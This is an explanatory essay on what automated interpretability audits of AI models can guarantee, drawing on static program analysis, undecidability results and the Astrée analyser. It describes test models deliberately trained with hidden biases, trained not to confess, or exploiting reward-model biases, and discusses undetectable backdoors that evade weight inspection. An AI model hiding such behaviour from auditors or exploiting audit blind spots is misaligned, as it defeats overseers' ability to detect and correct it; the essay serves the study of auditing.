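# What automated interpretability audits of AI models can guarantee: lessons from static program analysis

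## What is an interpretability audit, and what does it share with a program analyser?

In an automated interpretability audit, software, usually an AI agent, examines an AI model's internals as well as its answers and reports hidden or unwanted behaviour. The practice is new. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using agents: human audits take a lot of researcher time, and it is hard to check whether a human audit found everything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company has since used a tool of this kind in pre-release audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

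Software engineers have had a comparable tool, the static analyser, for about fifty years. It is a program that examines another program's code without running it and reports possible faults. Work on static analysis has produced theorems about what no analyser can do, a few analysers with real guarantees, and plenty of evidence about when programmers stop reading the output. Automated model audits are only about a year and a half old, so static analysis is a natural place to look for what they can guarantee.

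### A static analyser at work

The function below, in the language Python, splits a restaurant bill among a host's guests. The host pays nothing.

```
1  def share(bill, people):
2      guests = people - 1
3      if bill == 0:
4          return 0
5      return bill / guests
```

If the host dines alone, `people` is 1, `guests` is 0, and line 5 divides by zero and crashes the program. A tester finds this only by trying a party of one. A static analyser examines the code without running it. One common kind works through the lines and computes the range of values each variable could hold. Nothing limits `people`, so after line 2 `guests` could be any whole number. Line 3 tests only the bill, so at line 5 the range for `guests` still includes 0, and the analyser prints the warning "possible division by zero, line 5". This warning is an alarm, meaning a report that a fault is present, and it is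 correct.

Now suppose the programmer repairs the function by changing line 3 to `if people < 2:`. A party of one gets the answer 0 from line 4, and line 5 runs only when there is at least one guest. The program is now safe, but an analyser that keeps a separate range for each variable still prints its warning, which is now a false alarm. The new test narrows the range of `people` to 2 and above, but the analyser stores no link between the two variables, so it leaves the range of `guests` as it was at line 2.

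Suppose next that, after complaints, the designer makes the analyser report a division only where an earlier line explicitly sets the divisor to zero. This removes the false alarm, but also the correct alarm on the original function. That function now gets a clean report, meaning that the analysis raised no alarm, but it still crashes when the host eats alone, which makes the crash a missed fault.

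An analyser is *sound* if, under stated assumptions, it misses no fault of a stated class. It is *complete* if it raises no false alarms for that class. The range-tracking analyser is sound for division by zero, because each range it computes contains every value the variable can take, but it is not complete, because it raises a false alarm on the repaired function. The redesigned analyser is neither sound nor complete, because it misses the lone host and would also flag a division that the program never reaches. *Righting Software* (2004), an article in the magazine *IEEE Software*, observed that many useful tools are neither sound nor complete.

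Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone if the analyser can be useless in practice. Lecture slides from the University of Washington include a puzzle about finding a trivial way to get each. For division by zero, an analyser that flags every division in every program is sound, and one that never prints anything is complete.

A sound analyser's clean report rules out only errors in the "stated class", and only under the "stated assumptions". The class comes from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Here the specification is "never divide by zero", so a clean report doesn't show whether the function charges the guests the right amount. If the engineer tells the range-tracking analyser to assume that parties have at least two people, it will give the original, faulty function a clean report. The analyser is still sound under that assumption,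 but its report guarantees nothing about smaller parties.

### Two opposite uses of "sound"

People who verify programs and people who hunt for bugs mean different things by "sound". The programme of the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005) opened with a "Discussion on Soundness" between two position papers that disagreed on its definition. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, defines soundness as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. In *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, Godefroid (2005) calls a bug sound if it can actually occur and unsound if it is a false alarm, and argues that researchers should concentrate on finding the sound ones. An analyser that flags every division as a possible division by zero is sound by the first definition, but most of its reports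 are unsound by the second.

Both uses of "sound" come from logic, where a system is sound if everything it proves is true. *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (2014), a blog post, traces the split to what each kind of tool is meant to prove. A verifier is meant to prove that a program is correct, so it is unsound if it passes a faulty program, whereas a bug finder is meant to prove that a bug exists, so it is unsound if it raises a false alarm. Smaragdakis (2016) found the same reversal between static analysis and dynamic analysis, which runs the program. A sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis warns only of real ones. The confusion persists, with a POSTECH (2026) computer security course teaching that every reported bug is real if the algorithm is sound.

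From here on, "sound" has the sense that Xie and colleagues gave it, and "complete" means free of false alarms. A clean report from a sound analyser proves that the stated class of fault is absent. With any other analyser, "no error reports ≠ error free", as a University of Maryland slide puts it.

### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, rather than from code that a programmer wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. When the model runs, it converts the input text into long lists of numbers. Each layer of the network uses its weights to compute new lists from the previous ones,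 and the last layer's lists determine the next word. The lists in between are called activations. They change with every word of input, while the weights stay the same across conversations.

The model under audit is the target model, and the AI model that investigates it is the auditing agent. A black-box tool gives the agent new ways to use the target's inputs and outputs, for instance by forcing the target to begin its answer with particular words. A white-box tool reads or changes the weights or activations. Four white-box tools matter most:

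- A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect one concept of their choosing in a model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few active "features" from a large learned dictionary, and a person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for.
- An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.
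- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one turning an activation into text and the other turning the text back into the activation.

Activation oracles and NLAs are by far the easiest to use because they output readable prose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested an oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle correctly identified the word from the models' activations 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method.

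An NLA's prose can also be false, because training rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activation and never checks whether the text is true. In an example from Anthropic, an NLA run on a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as though it had been in the input, which it had not. A fluent but false statement in a tool's explanation is called a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that probes and sparse autoencoders presumably have less capacity to confabulate, because they apply only simple linear operations to the activations.

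### One audit from start to finish

Scoring an auditor requires knowing the right answer, so researchers deliberately train a test model to have an unwanted behaviour, called a planted behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours. One group expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

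The researchers built the target in this example from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and then told the model that it was PRISM-4. In a further round of training, they trained it not to confess when questioned.

The auditing agent was a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It was instructed to find the planted behaviour but given no hint of what it was. It could talk to the target and set the target's standing instructions. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues add that the agent kept a research log and a list of candidate behaviours.

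The agent also had a sparse autoencoder. The researchers had run the target on 50 general-purpose prompts, extracted the 50 strongest features at each token (a word or word fragment), and used another language model to discard tokens whose features had no common theme. Among the remaining features, the agent found some related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. It hypothesised that the target had unusual views on AI policy, and questioned it on the subject until the answers showed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI. Once the agent had written 25,000 tokens, the researchers' software prompted it to reduce its findings to ten predictions, and a separate language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

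In this audit, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder and in 1 of 16 with conversation alone. The detection rate, the share of known faults or planted behaviours that an audit finds, rose from about 6 to 50 percent with the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show a tool making a difference, and it overstates the value of sparse autoencoders, which gave little benefit across the benchmark as a whole. Even on this target, an activation oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two black-box tools each succeeded in 15.

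Other audits end in a written report. The target that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used had a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One of these biases was supposedly to give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. In a typical successful run, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, applied an NLA across the response, and found explanations that described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. It could then report the motive as well as the odd recipe. By Anthropic's account, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data uncovered the motive only 12 to 15 percent of the time.

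### How the parts correspond

| | Static analysis | Interpretability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object under examination | Program code | Model weights, and the activations they produce |
| What the examiner looks for | A fault, such as division by zero | An unwanted behaviour, such as a concealed political bias |
| Examiner | Static analyser | Auditing agent with its tools |
| Reader of the results | Developer reading warnings | Safety team reading findings |

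Another AuditBench target gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that never poses as an Anthropic researcher sees a well-behaved model, just as a tester who never tries a party of one sees a working function. Static analysis can catch the function's fault because it covers every party size at once, and white-box auditors hope that a model's internals will likewise reveal behaviour that no test triggered. None of the white-box tools helped on this target. One reason to be careful with the comparison is that activations, unlike code, exist only for inputs that somebody has run.

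The last row of the table is also changing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a test of Anthropic's auditing methods, a human auditor worked alongside the agent and could follow up its findings. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes audits for domain experts, such as general practitioners, who need not understand how AI systems work internally. A doctor without that knowledge cannot inspect the activations to check whether a finding is real, let alone judge what the audit might have missed.

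When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check an audit's findings against the known answer. With a new model they can't, so Bricken and colleagues ask, "Did our audit catch everything?" Suppose an agent spends its whole budget auditing such a model and raises no alarm. If the agent were a sound analyser, this result would rule out the stated class of fault. It isn't, so the model may still have a fault. The residual risk is the probability that it does, given everything the audit did and found. How large is that risk, and what does a clean report entitle anyone to believe?

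## Which guarantees do undecidability and complexity rule out?

An ideal auditor would work on any model, always finish, miss nothing and never raise a false alarm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such tool can exist for computer programs. Since 2025 several papers have used Rice's theorem, or results like it, to argue that nobody can verify the safety of AI systems. Some of these results limit what an audit of a neural network can achieve, but others concern a different kind of object or a question that an auditor doesn't need to answer.

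### Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on given data. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist.

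A perfect analyser for division by zero would solve the halting problem, by way of a function like this one:

```
1  def trap(bill, people):
2      run(program, data)
3      return bill / 0
```

Line 2 runs another program in isolation and ignores its result. If that program stops, line 3 divides by zero. If it never stops, the computer never reaches line 3, so `trap` never divides by zero. An analyser that always finished and was always right about whether `trap` divides by zero could therefore be used to determine whether the other program stops, for any program and data the user chose.

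Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning the output, crash or infinite loop that each input leads to. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to decide.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose some method could decide, for every program, whether it has a certain non-trivial property. Let S be a program that runs forever on every input and outputs nothing, and pick a program Q that differs from S in whether it has the property. Now take any program M and any data w, and build a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs Q on the new program's input. The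 new program computes what Q computes if M stops on w, and behaves like S if M never stops. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore reveal whether M stops on w. No method can determine that for every M and w, so no method can decide the property for every program.

Most of what a safety audit looks for is a property of this kind. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) assumes a perfect "judge", a function that accepts or rejects any output given the input. Even with such a judge, no program can decide for an arbitrary AI system whether the judge would accept everything the system outputs.

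### Four ways out

The theorem implies that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once, where "decidable" means that it always finishes with an answer (McCann, 2026, *Intent-Driven Computing*). An analysis can avoid this limit by giving up any one of the three properties.

A monitor that runs a program and watches for forbidden behavior is not guaranteed to finish. It raises a correct alarm if the program ever does something forbidden, but waits forever if the program never does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that this asymmetry is unavoidable for rules of the form "never do X". Finite evidence can confirm every violation, but no system of checkable evidence can confirm every case of compliance.

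Some analysers give up the guarantee of *no false alarms*. The range-tracking analyser from the bill-splitting example finishes and misses no division by zero, but it raises a false alarm on the repaired function. Abstract interpretation, the standard theory behind such analysers, provides a systematic way to make this trade. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier also makes it, letting small programs run in the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

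A tester can give up the guarantee of finding every fault, and instead run a program for a fixed number of steps and report only the faults that occur. Pérez-Acle measured how often such tests miss unsafe programs, using 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length tested.

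*All programs.* An analyser can accept only programs from some manageable class. The blockchain Ethereum limits the computation in each transaction, so no transaction can run forever. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, proposes a language in which an AI agent's program can act on the world only by issuing requests, such as one for a refund of a stated amount. A checker allows or denies each request under a written policy. The checker always finishes because it examines a finite piece of data rather than everything the program might do later. This guarantees only that every action obeyed the policy, which may still permit a harmful series of actions.

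### Does the theorem apply to a language model?

Undecidability doesn't apply to a language model on its own, because the model accepts only inputs up to a maximum length, its context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 positions, which is small by current standards, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, full-length inputs. The network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each one and stops. A computer could in principle run the model on every input and record the outputs, which would settle any question about the model's behaviour.

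The properties of a fixed-context model are decidable in principle because the list of cases to check is finite. But the list has 10^5000 cases, and the observable universe has only roughly 10^80 atoms, so even a computer the size of the universe could check only a negligible fraction of them. Decidability therefore gives an auditor no practical way to verify these properties.

Melo and colleagues want to avoid this undecidability by having developers build only systems that must halt. Developers could, for instance, add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, or a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. They note that halting only makes it decidable whether a system is aligned and doesn't make it so.

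Knowing that a program halts on every input does not guarantee that we can verify its behavior across all inputs. For example, a program could take any even number above 2 and report whether it is the sum of two primes. It would always halt, but Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century, is that it would never report "no". An exhaustive check needs a limit on the inputs as well as on the running time. Melo and colleagues assume inputs of fixed length in their main example, and they suggest about 2^80 steps, or around 10^24, as a tractable bound. The number of possible prompts of up to 1,000 tokens is far larger.

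Melo and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the search. The judge runs alongside the system and replaces each rejected output with a harmless default, so every output is acceptable by construction and nobody needs to analyse the network. They acknowledge that the main obstacle is writing the judge.

To build an agent, developers run a language model in a loop, let it write files and read them back, and give it tools for running code. With unlimited storage and time, such a system can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it in full. Melo and colleagues point out that, through looping, a model that always halts can become part of an agent that isn't guaranteed to halt.

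Real machines have limited memory, and Pérez-Acle works out how much this helps. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m different states, so if it has not misbehaved within 2^m steps, it has begun to repeat itself and never will misbehave. This makes it decidable whether such a program will ever misbehave. But any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2^m steps on some program of this kind, and a single megabyte is about eight million bits. The checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

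### How hard are finite networks?

The crudest way to check a network is to try every input. A cleverer method might exploit the network's structure. Complexity theory studies how fast the work must grow with the size of the problem, and its results for networks are discouraging.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks built from ReLUs, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It proved that deciding whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that always answered the question quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

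The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with the terms p, q and r, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)).

If all three terms are 0, this equals 0. If any of them is 1, the inner maximum is 0 and the result is exactly 1. The network replaces "not c" with 1 − c. A final node adds the results for all n clauses, so it outputs n only if every clause holds. A fast way to tell whether some input makes this network output n would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. Katz and colleagues then extend the argument to inputs with any value between 0 and 1.

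The output n could be a forbidden answer. The trigger for this bad behaviour would then be the solution to a puzzle built into the weights, and finding that trigger can take exponential time even if the auditor can see every weight.

Interpretability researchers also face a hard problem when they search for circuits, the small parts of a network that account for particular behaviours. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable even in simple feed-forward networks, and that accepting approximate answers often doesn't make them tractable.

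*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger hardness result for transformers, the architecture behind language models. The paper studies the problem of deciding whether a simplified transformer, in which each position attends to exactly one other, accepts any input. With no limit on input length, this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case a checker needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can check a very long count. The paper constructs transformers whose size grows only modestly with a number n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

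No context window could hold such an input, so a deployed model would never receive it. The length limit removes the cases this proof depends on, but not the difficulty that Katz and colleagues identified, which is finding a rare trigger among a finite but enormous number of possible inputs.

All these results are about the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to check, but the ones people train may not be among them. Katz and colleagues themselves proved safety properties of 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and every ReLU is either on or off, so a naive method might have had to check 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Their algorithm could ignore most of them.

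Undetectable backdoors are more troubling because somebody can create the hard cases on purpose. A backdoor is a secret way of altering an input so that the model behaves differently. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains some kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. According to the forum post *What progress have we made on automated auditing?*, even auditors who can read all the weights cannot efficiently find such backdoors in random feature regression models or wide ReLU networks with a single hidden layer.

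Those classes are narrow. In random feature regression, the input passes through a layer of random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the last step. The attacker hides the backdoor by choosing numbers that merely look random. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the theorem doesn't settle whether someone could hide a backdoor in one equally well. The post also notes that simple methods, such as a probe on the activations, can often tell when a particular input is using a backdoor. This is easier than showing in advance that a model has no backdoor.

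### The impossibility papers of 2025 and 2026

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a result called "no static audit completeness". It defines an audit as a finite set of tests, each of which checks the model's output on finitely many inputs. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input that no test covers and is safe on all others, it passes the audit even though it is unsafe.

The proof is correct, but despite the word "static", it is about testing. It does not apply to static analysis, which covers all inputs at once. Likewise, an auditor who reads the weights has information about the model's response to every input, however obscure its form. That auditor may still fail because the search is too hard. Tools that read activations fall in between. They need somebody to choose inputs, but the proof is only about outputs, so it does not rule out that activations on a harmless prompt could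 reveal the hidden behaviour.

Yao also proves that verifying safety on all inputs is coNP-complete, which complements the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues. Yao extends this to auditors who tolerate a small failure rate, but the extension holds only if that rate is below one input in 2^k, where k is the number of bits in the input. An auditor who accepts one failure in a thousand can estimate the rate by random sampling, however large the network.

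Yao also argues, wrongly, that finding a harmful input would take exponential effort for a model whose harmful outputs depend on a secret key. About half of all inputs trigger harm in this construction, so ten random tests would fail to find a harmful input only about once in a thousand attempts.

Gumbau Mezquita looks more broadly at verifying any highly general AI system, and replies directly to Melo and colleagues. Restricting systems to finite, halting machines makes each fixed system checkable in principle, but the check is intractable in the worst case, and no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. The intractability is a problem for anyone trying to verify a large model, while the lack of a general algorithm matters much less to an auditor, who has one model to examine.

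The same paper also considers systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status through the next change" and shows that no algorithm can predict for every system whether a safe version will have a safe successor. So an audit covers the version that the auditors examined, and a retrained model needs a new audit.

Another of the paper's theorems covers any verifier that inspects finitely many inputs at each stage and accepts a system that behaves well on all of them. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that passes every inspection but is unsafe at every stage. The proof requires that the verifier's choice of inputs be predictable. It constructs systems that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others, so one test on an unexpected input would expose them. But an adversary could make the systems harder to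 catch by having them misbehave on only one uninspected input, and the proof would still hold.

Pérez-Acle's theorem concerns a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether an AI assistant's program may run. It uses two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, and must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check. The two rulebooks cannot both be complete for any of three requirements: never perform a forbidden action, never let the output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. A time limit makes these requirements decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right must then spend about the full time limit on some program, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox.

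This is the most careful of the recent papers. Pérez-Acle states that the theorem does not show that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and proves that a gatekeeper can still approve everything on a well-chosen, checkable list without admitting anything forbidden. The theorem is about code that an agent submits, so it does not directly apply to an audit of the agent's weights.

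Other papers draw broader conclusions from the same mathematics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) groups many of the hardness results under the claim that alignment is not solvable, but grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. No method can predict the result for every input to a system that can run any program, but some important questions about such a system are easy to answer. For example, a user can make an agent misbehave if it will run whatever code they supply.

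### From "not for all" to "not for this one"

Rice's theorem implies that for every analyser there is a program that defeats it. The usual mistake in reading such theorems is to conclude that some single program defeats every analyser. That does not follow, and there is even less reason to conclude that the program or model being audited does so.

The short argument that the repaired bill function never divides by zero is a complete proof about that one program, even though division by zero is undecidable in general.

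The programs on which an analyser fails can be just as easy to understand. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches for a certificate of its own safety under a given rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, because the program would find it and perform the forbidden action. The search therefore never succeeds, which shows that the program is safe even though the rulebook cannot certify it. If someone added the program to the rulebook as a special case, the enlarged rulebook would still fail on a new program built in the same way.

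Some individual programs cannot yet be verified. Suppose a program checks every even number above 2 and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is true. That obstacle is specific to the program, and anyone who claims that a particular language model is unverifiable needs to give a similarly specific reason. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this, and says that whether a given deployed system ever falls into the gap the theorems describe is an empirical question.

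How often the gap matters depends on where the programs come from. In Pérez-Acle's random sample, short tests caught nearly everything, and the theorem's difficulty appeared reliably only in programs written to defeat the checker. Developers could produce a model that defeats their own auditors without intending to, if they retrained it each time an audit raised an alarm and stopped when the alarms stopped, because this would favour faults that the audit cannot detect.

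## How does a sound analyser earn its guarantee, and what does it cost?

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, works within the limits of Rice's theorem by allowing false alarms so that it misses no fault of a stated class. Its best-known product, the analyser Astrée, proved the flight-control software of an Airbus airliner free of division by zero, overflow and similar errors. The proof took two years of fitting the tool to one kind of program, and it relies on conditions that most software doesn't meet.

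### Computing with descriptions

The range-tracking analyser from the bill-splitting example uses a simple form of abstract interpretation. Across all runs, the variables usually have too many possible values at a given line to list, so the analyser works with a simpler description that is certain to cover them all. If x is between 0 and 8 before `x = x + 1`, it is between 1 and 9 afterwards.

Each kind of instruction needs an update rule, and soundness is a condition on these rules. Let d be a description, γ(d) the set of exact states it covers, F the real effect of the instruction and F♯ the update rule. The rule is sound if, for every d,

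F(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(F♯(d)).

A rule meets this condition if its new description covers every state the program could reach by executing the instruction. If every rule meets the condition, so does any sequence of them, and a fault outside the computed description cannot happen in any run. False alarms come from states that a description covers but no run reaches, as Miné (2017) explains in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*.

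### A loop worked by hand

Loops are the hard part, because the analyser can't determine in advance how many times they will run. The function below adapts an example from lecture slides by Jeon (2025).

```
1  def mark(n):              # n is a whole number from 0 to 9
2      cells = [0] * 10      # ten cells, numbered 0 to 9
3      x = 0
4      y = 0
5      while x < n:
6          x = x + 1
7          y = y + 1
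8      cells[x] = 1
9      cells[y] = 1
```

Lines 8 and 9 would crash the program if x or y were greater than 9. To find out whether that can happen, the analyser computes a range for each variable at line 5, and after every pass through the loop it enlarges the ranges to include the new values:

| Pass | x at line 5 | y at line 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
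| 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 10 |
| 12 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 11 |

The range for x stops growing at 9, because the test on line 5 lets only values below n into the loop, and n is at most 9. No test involves y, so its range grows forever and the analysis never ends.

The Cousots' remedy is *widening*, in which the analyser replaces any bound that is still changing after a pass with infinity. Here both ranges become "0 or more" after one pass, and another pass adds nothing, so widening can stop. The analyser then makes a further pass, called narrowing, to recover some of the lost precision. Only values of x up to 8 pass the test, so x is at most 9 when execution returns to line 5. Narrowing recovers nothing for y.

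The analyser has now proved that line 8 is safe for every permitted n, without running the function once. At line 9 it raises an alarm, because its range for y includes every number from 0 upwards. The alarm is false because the two variables start equal and rise together, which separate ranges can't express.

The richer *octagon* domain can remove the alarm because it also stores bounds on the sum and difference of two variables, that is, facts of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. At line 5, x − y is 0 on the first pass and stays 0 because the loop adds 1 to both variables. The analyser can then derive y ≤ 9 from x − y = 0 and x ≤ 9, which rules out the alarm. Octagons would also remove the false alarm on the repaired bill-splitting function, where `guests` is always one less than `people`.

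Some false alarms remain. Miné gives the example of a program that checks that x is not zero and then divides x by its absolute value. If x was between −10 and 10 before the check, a range can't record that 0 is now excluded, so the analyser still warns of a division by zero. One solution is to work backwards from the suspected crash. The divisor could be zero only if x were zero, which the check rules out, so the crash is impossible.

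### Astrée and the Airbus software

Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading or writing outside an array, and producing a number too large for its variable. The list of errors comes mainly from the definition of C, so nobody has to write a separate specification for each program. Users can add their own rules and assertions.

General-purpose analysers were too imprecise for this job. They typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which developed the tool. Even a rate of 1 percent would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 such operations. The Astrée team therefore set out to handle a single family of programs well. Work began in late 2001 on about 10,000 lines of avionics code, according to Mauborgne's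 slides *ASTRÉE: Abstract Interpretation in Practice*.

The programs in this family read the sensors, compute new commands, send them out, and repeat at the next clock tick. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes how the team tailored the tool to these programs. An early version raised 1,200 false alarms on the main target, which had 132,000 lines. The team refined the tool on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that each alarm was false, find where the analysis had lost precision, and fix it.

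Some alarms falsely warned that counters could overflow. Each counter goes up at most once per clock tick, and no flight lasts long enough to overflow it, so the team added a description that relates variables to the clock.

Digital filters needed new mathematics. A filter smooths a signal by computing each output from the previous two, for instance

new = 1.5 × last − 0.7 × previous + t,

where t depends on the input and lies, say, between −1 and 1. Suppose the previous two outputs were also between −1 and 1. An analysis with ranges then limits the next output to 3.2, the one after to 6.5, then 13.0, then 25.0, and so on without end, because it allows both earlier outputs to take their worst values together every time. They can't really do so. Write X and Y for the last two outputs, a and b for the two constants (1.5 and 0.7) and T for the largest size of t. Blanchet and colleagues proved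 that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, the filter preserves the condition

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k, for any k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))².

The pair (X, Y) therefore stays inside an ellipse. With the numbers above, the smallest k is about 37.5, and no output exceeds about 13.8. The team built such ellipses into Astrée, with a correction for rounding errors.

Octagons also had to be kept small, because their running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, and the program had about 10,000 variables that lasted for the whole run. Blanchet and colleagues split these variables into about 2,600 groups, averaging four variables each, and found afterwards that only 400 of the groups had improved the result.

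These refinements cut the 1,200 false alarms to 11, or 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes when it reused the list of helpful groups from an earlier run. In November 2003, the analyser raised no false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, and took 1 hour 20 minutes to run.

Airbus engineers later repeated the exercise on another control program, of about 200,000 lines. Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée: from Research to Industry* that each run took about six hours and that the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code, where widening happened too often and inflated the ranges. No setting the engineers could change would fix this, so Astrée's developers added an option in a new version, which left 327 alarms. Most of the rest came from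 a function that looks up values in a table. The engineers inserted an instruction to analyse each position in the table separately, and 11 alarms remained.

At least one of those 11 alarms was correct. The program checked that two hardware registers held large enough values and then divided by their sum, but hardware can change a register between the check and the division, so the sum could still be zero. Once the engineers had dealt with the last alarms, the analyser reported none.

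They had to settle all 467 alarms, because each one marks a gap in the proof. An alarm can also hide others. If a program divides by the same variable on two successive lines, Astrée raises an alarm only on the first, because it assumes the program would already have stopped if the variable were zero. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5 percent false-alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines of code would require several person-years of manual proof.

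The method scaled to larger programs within the family. Cousot (2007) puts the flight-control code of the larger A380 at a million lines, and Miné (2012), in *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, reports zero alarms on Airbus code of up to that size, after about 40 hours of computation. Moving to a different family took a new round of work. AstréeA, a successor for avionics programs whose tasks can interrupt one another, was tested on a program of 1.6 million lines. After four years it could analyse the whole program, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a document from ANR, the French agency that funded the work. Delmas and Souyris warn that even a change to a program within the original family can bring back so many false alarms that the supplier has to adapt the tool.

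### What the proof rested on

The Airbus programs were unusually easy to reason about. They never allocated memory while running, none of their functions called itself, and they used pointers, which let C code refer to arbitrary places in memory, in only one limited way. Astrée rejects constructs that it doesn't support. Most programmers would find these rules too restrictive, but makers of safety-critical software often follow such rules anyway.

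The team also had to define the language exactly. The C standard leaves some details open, such as the size of a whole number, so the team fixed them for the particular machine. They relied on hardware that follows the IEEE 754 standard for rounding, and on a compiler that does not merge a multiplication and an addition into one step with a slightly different result.

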